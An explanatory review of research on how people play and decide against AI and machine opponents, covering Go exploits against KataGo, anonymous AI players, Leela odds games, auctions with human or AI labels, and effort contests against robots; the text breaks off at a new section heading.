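By 2023, the best programs for the board game Go had for years been far stronger than any professional. That February, the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against one of them, KataGo, without computer help during play.

Pelrine was using a weakness that a computer had found. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Pelrine, had trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. In Go, a connected group is captured when it has no empty points left next to it. KataGo treated ring-shaped groups as safe until it was too late to save them.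 Pelrine studied the method and learned to carry it out himself.

A decent human player would notice the danger, so the trick is worth trying only against a program. Knowing that the opponent was a program therefore mattered a great deal, but that knowledge alone would not have been enough to find the flaw. Professionals had knowingly played against Go programs for years without regularly exploiting it, and finding it took a large automated search with access to KataGo itself. The same attack also worked against other leading Go programs, though less reliably.

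KataGo's weakness has been difficult to repair. Its developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and colleagues tested that repair and two others, one that repeatedly trained the program against new attackers and one that used a different type of neural network. The repairs helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions, mostly with variations on the same ring. This leaves a human opponent worse placed than Pelrine was, because each repair can make a memorised method useless, and finding a new one takes another search.

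### Systems that played anonymously

Some developers have avoided this problem by not telling people they were playing a machine. Around New Year 2017, an unknown player using the names Magister and Master won 60 fast games on two Go websites, against many of the world's best professionals. The player was a new version of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that the games were unofficial tests to check that the new version worked as well as hoped. The need for testing doesn't explain why DeepMind kept the program's identity secret. The secrecy was also incomplete, because people suspect a program when an account never loses to professionals.

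In 2019, DeepMind anonymously entered AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in the game's public rankings. Blizzard, the game's publisher, said that anonymity would help control the test by keeping matches as close as possible to normal ones and conditions the same throughout. Players had to opt in, so they knew they might meet AlphaStar but not when. The final version ranked above 99.8% of active players.

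After losing five games to AlphaStar, the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, beat a different version of it in a live exhibition match earlier that year. He kept raiding its base with a small force, and it kept pulling its whole army back, which gave him time to build a stronger army. Opponents who know that they face a program can look for a loop like this and repeat it, which anonymity helped to prevent. A rating earned anonymously may therefore overstate how well the program would do against people who knew about it and had studied it.

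Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate privately, form alliances and often betray their allies. If six humans know that the seventh player is a machine, they can refuse to ally with it or combine against it, and its results will then reflect their attitudes as well as its skill. Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 online games with 82 people in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice the other players' average, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The researchers found no in-game message showing that a player thought Cicero was an AI.

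These results show how good the systems were against people who mostly treated them as human. We can't tell from them whether knowing the truth would have changed how people played, because nobody tested the same version against a similar group who had been told it was an AI. Lee Sedol knew he was playing an AI when he won one of five games against the earlier AlphaGo, but his result isn't comparable with Master's 60 wins because he faced a weaker version and had hours to think instead of seconds. The developers also didn't record what each opponent believed, and some had guessed they were playing an AI.

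### What a single match can't settle

We can't know whether Kasparov resigned because his opponent was a computer, since he never faced the same position, after the same moves, against a person. The other games of the match don't provide that comparison, and they also affected each other. Kasparov wrote that game 2 left a scar and kept him from concentrating fully afterwards, so the six games are closer to one observation than to six independent ones.

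Kasparov also faced conditions that he would not have faced against a human opponent. IBM was sponsor, organiser and opponent, and it refused to give him printouts of the program's calculations during the match. Kasparov says in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that the computer crashed more than once, and calls this one of the biggest challenges he faced. These conditions could have upset him even if he had no particular beliefs about how machines play chess.

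Most of the explanations come from people with a stake in the story, often many years later. They also concern famous failures. Ordinary games between grandmasters and programs in the 1990s, won or lost for normal reasons, received little attention.

Judgements about which moves were mistakes can change as chess engines improve. Nunn was convinced in 1998 that Kasparov could have won game 4 by advancing a pawn at move 51. In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) checked the line with a much stronger engine, which found a defence that holds the draw. Deep Blue's logs show that it had found the same defence during the game. Kasparov's decision not to advance the pawn had looked like a failure of nerve for sixteen years, but it may have been reasonable. In the next part of the series, Silver (2015) used the engine to identify a win that Kasparov really had missed and that had gone unnoticed.

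## Large records of play against bots

People have played more than a million games on Lichess, a free chess website, against bots (programs with their own accounts) that start with fewer pieces. Lichess clearly labels its bots, so players knew they were facing a machine.

### Odds games against Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers run versions that specialise in odds games, in which the engine starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. Leela would beat anyone in a normal game, so a loss shows little about how well the person decided. But a player who starts with an extra rook has a winning position and can lose only by making mistakes. If knowing that the opponent is a machine makes people play worse, some of the resulting mistakes should appear in these games.

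For years, strong players usually won such games. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster and economist David Smerdon describes his six-game match against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. Three-quarters of the people who answered a survey beforehand expected the engine to win easily. Smerdon blundered his extra piece in the first game, lost, and began to fear that they were right. He changed his approach and won the other five games. He gave up pawns to force exchanges and chose an opening that blocks the centre, which left the engine fewer chances for tactics. He concluded that simplifying the position mattered more than playing the objectively strongest moves. Some of his choices may have raised his centipawn loss while improving his chances of winning, and he made them because he knew his opponent was an engine.

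Leela did much better than Komodo after its developers trained it specifically for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports an unofficial match in which Leela started without a knight against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games, with two draws. A version of Komodo had won only 3 of 21 games in its knight-odds matches against grandmasters, and lost 10. All these grandmasters knew they were playing a machine, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference.

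An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 tested Leela under stricter conditions than most online play. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 19 strong players faced it at a chess club, where organisers could rule out cheating and offered prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook.

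This result gives Leela a *performance rating* of 2321, the rating of a player expected to score equally well against the same opponents. Under the rating formula, a player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points. Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a D of about 155. Adding this to its opponents' average rating of 2166 gives 2321. That is roughly the level of a FIDE Master, a title two ranks below grandmaster. The true figure may be higher, since most of the opponents were aged 12 to 23 and young players often improve faster than their ratings do.

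No human player won a rook-odds game with a score below 97% on Lichess's accuracy scale, and some lost with 90–92%. The scale converts each engine evaluation into a win percentage, 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)), where c is the player's lead in centipawns, and then measures how far each move lowers it. A mistake that worsens the evaluation by one pawn lowers the win percentage from 59 to 50 if the player was one pawn ahead, but only from 95 to 93 if the player was eight pawns ahead. High accuracy is therefore easier to achieve with a large lead, so scores from odds games aren't directly comparable with scores from even games.

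By 6 December 2025, people had played 1,002,197 games against the odds bots, including about 698,000 against the version that starts without a queen. In March 2026, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, announced the result of a challenge for strong players (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). He had offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight.

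Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, who had three minutes each per game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed to beat Leela before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won by 20 points to 14. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped. Knowing throughout that he was playing a machine didn't prevent him from learning to beat it.

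### Why people lose from winning positions

Leela's developers have trained it to exploit human errors. In Kaufman's forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developer Kolby McGowan explains that a Leela network trains by playing a piece down against a network that imitates humans. Leela learns how people play, which helps it find moves they are likely to miss.

The way Leela searches for a move also exploits errors. An engine normally explores possible continuations and spends more of its search on the moves that turn out best for each side. When it is a queen down, a long search of this kind finds the right answer to each of its traps, so it stops setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how the search treats the opponent's replies:

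1. When it is the opponent's turn, the search explores replies in the usual way for a set number of visits.
2. It then records what share of those visits went to each reply.
3. From then on, it keeps choosing replies in those proportions, even if further search shows that one of them is a mistake.

Suppose six of the first ten visits go to a tempting capture and four go to the correct defence. Leela would score 0.9 points on average after the capture and 0.1 after the defence. The new search gives the trap a value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 points. An ordinary search would eventually explore almost only the correct defence, and give the trap a value of about 0.1.

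Joshi tested both methods with queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The fixed opponent was presumably another program, which can't feel intimidated, so the improvement against it came from how the bots played. The new search also added about 150 rating points to the bots' results against people online. Those people knew they were playing a bot both before and after the change, so this gain probably came from the bots' play too.

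The online records also have biases that make Leela look stronger. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games with many handicaps, suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or take a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing stay interested and play on. One user with more than a thousand games distorted the results for a whole rating band. A commenter on the analysis said they resign more readily than usual because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. The analysis also suggests that people copy Leela's fast pace even when they have plenty of time.

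People who copy that pace could play worse. Giving rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in fast games against some of the world's top 50 players, compared with 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. This gap of nearly 600 points is somewhat larger than the gap of about 500 that chess players usually expect between the two speeds.

Some of this behaviour, such as resigning early, could be a reaction to the bot label, but unrated games and guaranteed rematches could encourage the same carelessness against another human. In Jerusalem, Leela often allowed a draw by repetition when the opening had gone badly for it, and weaker players tended to accept. They gave up half a point from a winning position, perhaps because they expected the machine to outplay them, but the draw also earned prize money.

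To separate these explanations, we would need to know how often people waste the same advantage against strong human opponents. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* found no comparable records. The networks that imitate humans could be a rough substitute, since they have no information about who the opponent is. If people did clearly worse against Leela than a network of the same rating did, the cause would be something about how people react to the bot, though it might be the bot's pace and not the label.

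### The same players against bots and people

Another approach is to compare the same people's moves against bots and against humans. Riedl and Bogert (2024) collected much of the necessary data in *Who Benefits from AI?*. They took 403,010 Lichess games that 52,251 people played against labelled bots and used a strong engine to calculate the accuracy of every move, which averaged 88%. They also sampled 3,000 people who had played at least one bot and calculated their accuracy in games against other humans.

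Riedl and Bogert asked whether people improve by studying an engine's analysis of their games. They used the games against humans to check whether any improvement carried over, not to test whether the same person plays worse against bots.

Even a direct comparison would need care, because people mostly use bots for practice and may try unfamiliar openings or concentrate less. They also tend to choose difficult opponents. The average bot rating was 1693 and the average human rating 1589, and people lost 57% of the games. An analyst could adjust for ratings and time limits, but bots would still play differently from humans of the same strength. Any remaining gap would therefore combine the effect of knowing the opponent is a bot with the effect of how bots play.

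Riedl and Bogert left out unrated games because people probably make less effort in them. The online odds games are all unrated, which is another reason to doubt that people played their best in them.

### New computer opponents in a racing game

Researchers studied what happened in a multiplayer online racing game when AI-powered opponents replaced rule-based ones, which follow instructions written by programmers. On average, people played less and performed worse after the change. The researchers called this a discouragement effect.

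The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose players who meet the new opponents go from 10 races a week to 7, while similar players who don't meet them go from 10 to 9. The second group's drop of 1 must have another cause, such as the end of a school holiday, so the researchers would subtract it from the first group's drop of 3, leaving an estimated effect of −2 races a week. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new opponents. The researchers made this more plausible by matching players with similar ones in the other group.

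The new opponents made races more competitive, which discouraged people, but also more immersive, which encouraged them. The discouraging effect was stronger on average, although highly skilled and competitive players responded better. People performed best against weak opponents but were most engaged against opponents about as good as themselves. Adding more AI opponents helped up to a point and then did harm.

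These findings fit the idea that people become discouraged against difficult opponents, but they don't show that people respond worse to a machine than to a human, because the old opponents were machines too. It is unclear whether players knew about the change. Even if the game had announced it, the study couldn't separate the effect of the announcement from that of the new driving style, because both would have arrived at the same time. Performance may also have fallen partly because the opponents got better. If the performance measure includes finishing position, for example, faster opponents would lower it even if people drove as well as before.

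The online shooting game PUBG made nearly the opposite change in 2020, when it added AI opponents that weaker players could beat. *Interlopers or Catalysts?* found that this increased engagement, with players spending about 50% more time in the game and playing in teams 28% more, according to the University of Florida (2026). Its data on 3,798 players run from December 2019 to August 2020, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). Players knew that some opponents were AI but couldn't tell which ones during a match. The researchers attribute the increase to players gaining confidence from winning more often.

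Together, the two games suggest that a computer opponent's difficulty affects people's motivation more than the fact that it is a computer. But the games differ in many other ways, and neither study changed only what players were told. Playing more also doesn't mean deciding better, since easy wins could keep people playing without improving their choices.

### Suspecting that an opponent is using an engine

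Online chess players often suspect that a human opponent is secretly using an engine. If this suspicion makes them play worse, the belief alone may be enough to hurt their play, even when the opponent isn't using one.

In *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez concluded that suspicion of cheating is enough on its own to harm a player's performance, and that many people play below their ability online because of it. They paired 24 strong Spanish players for two games each against an anonymous opponent. Some played unaided, some used an engine throughout, and others could ask for an engine's help three times. In interviews afterwards, players said they became suspicious when an opponent's moves were hard to understand, or when the opponent's strength or timing seemed inconsistent.

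The interviews are only weak evidence for this, because only one of the unaided players suspected his opponent. The other suspicious players had engine help, so their moves don't show how well they were thinking. The preliminary findings also rely on what players said about their games and include no measure of move quality.

Smerdon's research on cheating suggests that playing badly may lead people to suspect their opponent, rather than the reverse. Pinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* describes a tournament in which eight players sometimes received engine suggestions at important moments. At the end, players could spend points to accuse others of cheating, and gained a point if they were right. They were right 69% of the time. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not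 the opponent had cheated. Accusations were no more likely when the opponent had played more engine moves. Smerdon thinks people may suspect cheating because they would rather not blame themselves.

Some invented numbers show how this can create the impression that suspicion harms play. Suppose people play badly in 30 of 100 games for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Afterwards, they suspect their opponent in half of the bad games but only a tenth of the good ones:

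| | Played badly | Played well | Share played badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected the opponent | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Did not suspect the opponent | 15 | 63 | 19% |

Suspicious players did far worse, even though suspicion had no effect on any move. A difficult opponent could also cause both the mistakes and the suspicion.

One of Smerdon's other results does support Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez. Players who thought they had faced a cheater also performed worse in the rest of the tournament, and most described feeling powerless. Bad play in a later game can't have caused an earlier suspicion. However, players made their accusations after the tournament, when later losses could already have influenced their beliefs about earlier games. A player in poor form might also have blundered and felt suspicious throughout. With only eight players, one or two such cases could produce the pattern.

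Suspicion is often mistaken, too. In a second test, Smerdon asked more than 4,000 people to judge whether someone had cheated in each of seven games. They could see an engine's evaluation of every move but were right only about 54% of the time. Many players who think they are facing an engine are therefore probably facing a human playing without one. Experiments that randomly assign a description of the opponent before play begins avoid the problem of causal direction, because how people play can't affect what they are told.

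Even if suspecting an opponent of cheating does harm play, the finding may not apply to people who knowingly play a bot. Someone who suspects cheating may feel angry about the unfairness or spend time looking for proof, but neither is likely when the website has labelled the opponent as a bot.

### A blind test in Delft

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, asked 24 players to tell whether they were playing a human or an engine. The players had an average Lichess rating of 1564, and each played eight games with five minutes on the clock, two against each of four opponents. The opponents always took about ten seconds to move, so that their speed wouldn't reveal their identity. After each game, the player guessed who or what the opponent had been.

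| Opponent | Strength | Games in which players guessed "engine" (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| A human | Rated 1136 | 14 |
| Maia, an engine trained to copy human moves | About 1100 | 15 |
| Stockfish, a leading engine, on a low setting | Slightly above the average participant | 30 |
| Stockfish at full strength | Far above any human | 36 |

Players thought for longer and made slightly higher-scoring moves against full-strength Stockfish than against the other opponents. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that people play worse when they believe they are facing an engine. Eisma and colleagues scored each move by how far it lowered the player's win percentage, and players were soon losing badly to Stockfish. A mistake that loses a pawn lowers the percentage from 50 to 41 in an even position, but only from 5 to 3.5 if the player is already eight pawns behind. Players could therefore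 have made serious mistakes against Stockfish that barely affected their scores.

Stockfish was the strongest opponent and the one players most often took for an engine, so the averages can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of Stockfish's strength. Comparing only games against the same opponent would help. For example, players thought they had faced an engine in 14 of the 48 games against the human, and an analyst could check whether they played worse in those games than in the rest. But players guessed after the game, so their mistakes could have influenced the guess, as in Smerdon's tournament. The researchers also told players that their task was to identify the opponent, not to win, and asked them to think aloud, which may have affected their play.

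Maia could be useful for further experiments because researchers could believably describe it as a human to some players and as an engine to others. Players took it for a human in 33 games, almost as often as they correctly identified the real human (34).

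## Contests in which only the description of the opponent changes

Ferraz and Houf ran a live auction with a crossed design in February and March 2026, in which 1,395 UK residents bid against another participant or an AI agent. Auctions suit experiments on labels because every decision is a number, although a lower bid isn't always a better decision.

### An auction in which both bidders pay

Two players competed for a prize of 100 points. Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far, and either player could click at any time, even the one in the lead. The round ended when the player who was behind gave up or let ten seconds pass without bidding. Both players paid their own final bids, but only the higher bidder received the prize. With final bids of 60 and 55, for example, the winner earned 40 points and the loser lost 55.

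Under these rules, the price can climb far above the value of the prize. Suppose the leader has bid 100 and the other player 95. The trailing player loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. If the opponent keeps going, the extra bid adds only 10 points to the loss. Bidding once more is therefore worthwhile if the opponent is more than 10% likely to give up next. The opponent then faces the same choice. In 14% of pairs, the average closing price over the whole session was more than 100.

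A player's best choice in these contests depends heavily on whether they believe the opponent might give up. Another bid can make sense at almost any price if the opponent might, but it is best to stop at once if the opponent never will. A description that changes this belief could therefore give people a good reason to bid differently.

Each pair played 30 rounds. Before they started, participants read one of nine descriptions of the opponent. Some named a single type, such as "a human" or "an AI", others gave two types equal odds, and one said only "an opponent". All the descriptions were true, so everyone who read "a human" played against one.

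There were two AI agents, and participants read that an agent was "trained to imitate humans" or "trained to play optimally". Both learned from about 104,000 actions by 206 pairs of people. The imitating agent copied typical play, while the optimising agent gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well. "Optimally" refers to this training goal, since Ferraz and Houf know of no worked-out best strategy for the game. In practice, the two agents played much alike.

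### Adding up the effects

Ferraz and Houf separated the label effect from the opponent effect with a regression, which treats each pair's average closing price as a sum:

price = baseline + effect of the opponent faced + effects of the opponents named + unexplained variation

The baseline is 56.2 points, the price when two people played each other and had read only that they faced "an opponent". Each type of opponent named in the description, whether for certain or as one of two possibilities, adds its own amount to this baseline.

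If a participant read that the opponent was equally likely to be a human or an AI trained to play optimally, and in fact faced that AI, the predicted price is 56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8 − 9.3 = 44.8. The estimates add 6.7 points for the possible human, and subtract 8.8 for the possible AI and 9.3 for how the AI actually played. The regression can separate these amounts because other participants faced the same AI after reading a different description.

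All of these figures are for the median pair. Nearly 4% of pairs bid an average of 200 points or more, and they would dominate a mean.

The sum is valid only if a label has the same effect whether the opponent is a human or an agent. The data allow only a partial check of this, because no participant who was told the opponent was definitely human played against an agent. When two people played each other, both read the same description, so if it made one bid more, the other faced a more aggressive opponent. Part of the estimated label effect may therefore be a reaction to the opponent's bidding.

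### Opposite effects of two labels

| Type of opponent named | Change in median price (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 | 0.021 |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | 0.013 |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| "An AI", with no further detail | −3.2 | 0.28 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the label had no effect. The prize was 100 points, so each point is 1% of the prize. Naming a possible human raised the price by 6.7 points, and naming a possible optimising machine lowered it by 8.8 points. The gap was 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 25.1.

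The bare "AI" label had no detectable effect, which matters because disclosure rules often require saying only that the counterpart is an AI. But a rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true effect could be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 3. The table compares each label with the neutral wording "an opponent", but someone choosing between "a human" and "an AI" would want the gap between those two, which is about ten points. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of the description matters, rather than the distinction between human and machine itself. The results show that the content matters, but they are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the distinction alone.

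The labels seem to have changed one kind of bid, the raise a player makes while already ahead. A player who is behind has to raise or lose the round, but a player who is ahead can wait. People often raised their own leading bids anyway, and for the typical participant these raises made up just over half of what they added to the price. In the baseline condition, the typical participant raised 1.2 times per round while ahead and 2.4 times in reply to the opponent. Describing the opponent as possibly human added 0.6 raises while ahead, and describing it as an optimising machine removed 0.7. Neither label clearly changed the number of replies.

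So the labels had little effect on the choice between 95 and 105, which is where the trap lies, but they did affect bids that the player wasn't forced to make. Such bids can still be useful, because they make it more expensive for the opponent to catch up. If the leader in the earlier example goes from 100 to 105 unprompted, the player on 95 must bid 110 to continue, which is worthwhile only if the chance of the leader giving up next is above 15%, instead of 10%. A leader who thinks the opponent is a person may hope to scare them off. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human opponent may make people more competitive, while pushing an optimising machine may seem futile. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and the experiment can't tell these explanations apart.

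After the last of 30 rounds, participants guessed whether they had faced a human or an AI, and earned 15p if they were right. Overall, 78% guessed an AI, including 67% of those who had faced a person and 61% of those who had read that the opponent was definitely human. Ferraz and Houf infer that the human label can raise prices without people believing it. That may be true, but 39% of those who read this label did guess a human, and a change in their bidding alone could have moved the median. Others might have believed the label in early rounds, bid accordingly, and stopped believing it before they guessed.

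There was little support for other possible explanations. People replied to bids about as quickly under every label, so the labels didn't work by changing the pace of the auction. Their effects also didn't clearly depend on age, willingness to take risks, attitudes towards AI or any other characteristic participants had reported beforehand.

The main reason to doubt the label effects is that each combination of description and possible opponents ran as a separate session, so any other difference between sessions could look like a label effect. The 206 pairs who read "a human" all took part in the first session, before the baseline pairs, because the agents had to learn from their play. Everyone who read about an optimising machine took part between 19 and 22 March. Other people faced the optimising agent on those days after reading vaguer descriptions, which provides a fairer comparison,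 but the reported p-values treat each pair as independent and don't account for differences between sessions.

### Did people who bid less decide better?

Lower bids wasted fewer points. If the loser finishes one step (5 points) behind, a closing price of 56.2 means the players pay 107.4 points in total for a prize of 100 and together lose about 7. If the optimising-machine label lowers the price to 47.4, they pay 89.8 and gain about 10. If the human label raises it to 62.9, they lose about 21. These amounts are illustrative, since a loser who is more than one step behind pays less.

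However, the optimising-machine label was also associated with fewer pairs in which both players finished the 30 rounds with positive earnings. The drop was 4.6 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 8.9), which is large given that only about 8.5% of all pairs managed this. Two people can both do well by taking turns winning with low bids. If one bids 5 and the other gives up immediately, the pair earns 95 points. A label could make the typical pair bid less and still prevent a few pairs from taking turns, perhaps because people see no point in trying this with a machine they think is optimising against them.

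Actually facing an agent also made it rarer for both sides to finish ahead, which happened in 14.9% of human pairs but only 5.1% of pairs with an agent. The agents had been trained on 206 human pairs, and both sides had finished ahead in only 28 of them, so the training data contained few truces. Agents built to cooperate might have done better. The median price started higher against agents than between people, at about 75 points in the first round compared with 47, but was lower by the third or fourth round. A study with a single round would therefore have found that facing an agent had the opposite effect on price.

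The price and the number of successful pairs don't measure a participant's own earnings, which matter most when the opponent is a machine with no use for money. The best way to earn more also depended on the opponent. A person could beat these agents only by raising while ahead, which the optimising-machine label discouraged. People who read that label may have lost less money in the rounds they lost, but also missed some rounds they could have won at a profit.

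The payment rules also make it harder to call high bids mistakes. The prize was worth 20p, and participants who ended below zero received no bonus but owed nothing. Someone far below zero late in the session could therefore keep bidding without losing real money.

On balance, the human label looks more harmful than any of the AI labels in this auction. It raised the price without detectably increasing how often both players finished ahead. It is unclear whether the optimising-machine label improved decisions, because it reduced waste but was also associated with fewer truces.

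### Human bids under a computer label

*The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal* (Teubner, Adam and Riordan, 2015) reports an earlier experiment that replayed human bids. First, 72 students bid against each other in groups of three. About a week later, 48 other students each bid against two computers, which entered the first students' bids. Everyone took part in 30 auctions, in which each bidder made one secret bid and the highest bidder won and paid that amount. Because the bids were secret, the computers didn't need to react to anyone, and the label could change only the human bidder's behaviour.

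Each bidder knew the item's value to them, a random number from 11 to 110. A lower bid leaves more profit but is less likely to win. If all three bidders are indifferent to risk, the equilibrium bid is 10 plus two-thirds of the value above 10, so a bidder who values the item at 85 should bid 60.

Average bids were almost the same whether the rivals were described as people or computers. In auctions where the item was worth at least 60, students facing computers bid 0.5 points less than those facing people, after adjustment for the item's value and a few other factors. The standard error was 0.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The bidder who valued the item most won about nine auctions in ten under either description.

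Teubner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people bid less against computers, based on a model that also adjusts for heart rate, where the difference grows to about 3 points. But the label seems to have affected heart rate too. Just before students bid on valuable items, their heart rate was 3.9% above its resting level when they faced people and 1.8% above when they faced computers. Adjusting for something the label changed can create a difference the label didn't cause, because a student who stays calm against people may not be comparable to one who stays calm against a computer. The result without the heart-rate adjustment is therefore the better guide, and it shows no clear effect on bids.

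Students facing people also had stronger skin responses, a sign of emotion, than students facing computers when they learned whether they had won. Those whose heart rates rose more tended to bid less, a pattern absent among students facing computers. So the label can change how people feel during a contest without much changing how well they decide.

If people did bid slightly less against computers, that was probably an improvement. The estimates imply a typical bid of about 72 for an item worth 85, which is 12 points above the equilibrium.

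A 2008 experiment by Van den Bos and colleagues, which Teubner and colleagues describe, gives clearer evidence of an improvement. It used a similar replay of human bids, but the item had the same value for everyone and nobody knew exactly what it was. In such auctions the winner is often the person who has overestimated the value most and so pays too much, which is called the winner's curse. People overpaid in this way when they bid against other people but not when they bid against computers. This fits Ferraz and Houf's finding that people bid more when they think they may be competing with a person.

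### Effort against a faster robot

Clicking on a bid takes almost no effort, so auctions can't show whether people stop trying when they face a machine. The letter-counting contest with a robotic arm is a better test. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues first reported the contest in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (2019), and Dreyfuss and colleagues later compared it with a version in which the robot's points helped the person.

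Each person competed in ten two-minute rounds, counting how often the letter G appeared in a string of 20 characters and putting a block in the matching bin. After a wrong answer, they had to wait ten seconds before submitting another. The robot's speed changed at random between rounds. A screen showed both sides' projected scores, and every five seconds a robotic voice read out the person's current chance of winning.

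The person's chance of winning the prize, in per cent, was 50 plus their score minus the robot's. If both scored 20, the person had a 50% chance, and if the robot scored 40 instead, the chance fell to 30%. One more correct answer added one percentage point in either case, so a person who cared only about expected winnings had no reason to work less against a faster robot.

Disappointment gives people such a reason if they feel losses more strongly than gains. If a loss weighs exactly twice as much as an equal gain, a chance p of winning a prize v is worth p²v. For a prize of $2, raising the chance from 50% to 51% is worth about 2 cents, while raising it from 30% to 31% is worth about 1.2 cents.

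The drop in effort was small. A typical score was about 20 points, and people scored less than two points lower against the fastest robot, which scored 45, than against the slowest, which scored 5. People also didn't become steadily more discouraged, as average scores rose from 19.7 in the first round to 22.0 in the tenth, presumably through practice.

People competing against a faster robot felt less competent at the task and liked the robot less, but they evidently worked almost as hard. When the robot's points helped them, they liked a faster robot more, and their view of their own ability suffered much less.

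A fast robot didn't discourage people in the helpful version, which suggests that the drop in effort in the other version wasn't simply a reaction to a score they couldn't hope to match. Discouragement by a high score also isn't specific to machines. In the contest between two people on which Kshirsagar and colleagues based their design, the economists Gill and Prowse had already found that the second player made less effort after seeing a high score from the first, especially when the prize was large.

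### Trying harder after losing to a computer

People can also perform better after falling behind a machine. Spatola and Normand (2020), in *Human vs. machine*, led participants to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had, once on a test of suppressing automatic responses and once on an intelligence test. Those who believed the agent had beaten them performed better afterwards, unless they felt uncomfortable with or threatened by the agent.

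Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes the intelligence test in more detail. About 75 students took part in each experiment. The agent was a recorded video of a pulsating blob, and its scores were invented. After 24 puzzles, one group was told that the agent was ahead, another that it was behind, and a third was told nothing about scores. In the next set of puzzles, the students who thought they were losing found the right answers faster than the others but didn't get more of them right.

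The researchers chose the scores at random, so the improvement among students who thought they were losing must have come from what they heard about the agent, not from a difference in ability. But no group heard that a human was ahead, so it is unclear whether a human rival would have had the same effect. Such Science notes that in earlier research, losing to other people often led to self-doubt and worse performance. Spatola and Normand think a computer may threaten a person's social image less, and so can serve as a standard to beat. That is plausible, but it relies on comparing studies with different tasks and participants.

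The exception for people who felt threatened is harder to interpret. Students answered the attitude questions after the second set of puzzles, so those who had struggled with it may have felt more threatened. Those who felt threatened were also more likely to think that such systems can improve, so they may have expected to fall even further behind. That expectation could matter more with current AI systems, which people can see improving each year.

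These students worked more efficiently when they were behind, whereas the letter counters worked slightly less. One possible reason is that the letter counters were competing for a money prize and could hear their chance of winning it fall as the robot sped up. The robot's speed also kept changing, so they could predict little about the next round from a single bad one. The students had one score to beat on an intelligence test, and many people care about doing well on such a test for its own sake. People's effort against a machine probably depends on whether catching up still seems possible and worthwhile to them.

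Only a comparison with human partners can show whether the machine itself makes a difference. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019), people completed a task in sequence with either humans or robots for the same pay, and those who worked with robots performed worse. Corgnet and colleagues attribute this to the lack of the social pressure and concern for others that make people work harder together. However, this was joint work, not a contest, and a rival gives people different reasons to make an effort.

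*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports that personas generated by a language model aimed lower in StarCraft II when they knew their opponent was a superhuman AI. The study reports only ratings of toxicity, fairness and trust for its 32 human players, so the evidence that people aim lower is weaker than it may appear.

Creative contests could provide a cleaner test of effort. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2023) planned to have 1,000 people compete on a creative task, either only against each other or also against AI. If contestants can't see rival entries before they submit their own, the AI's work can't influence what they write. Any difference in quality between the groups would then have to come from knowing that an AI was competing.

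## Games of reasoning, cooperation and trust

Laboratory games with simple rules make it easier to tell whether people decide worse when told their counterpart is a machine. Researchers know the payoffs and the machine's choices, so they can calculate what each decision earned. In some of these games, people learn nothing about the other side's choices until the end, so those choices can't influence how they play. Any difference between playing against a person and playing against a machine is then a label effect, even when everyone has been told truthfully which one they face.

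### Guessing lower against language models

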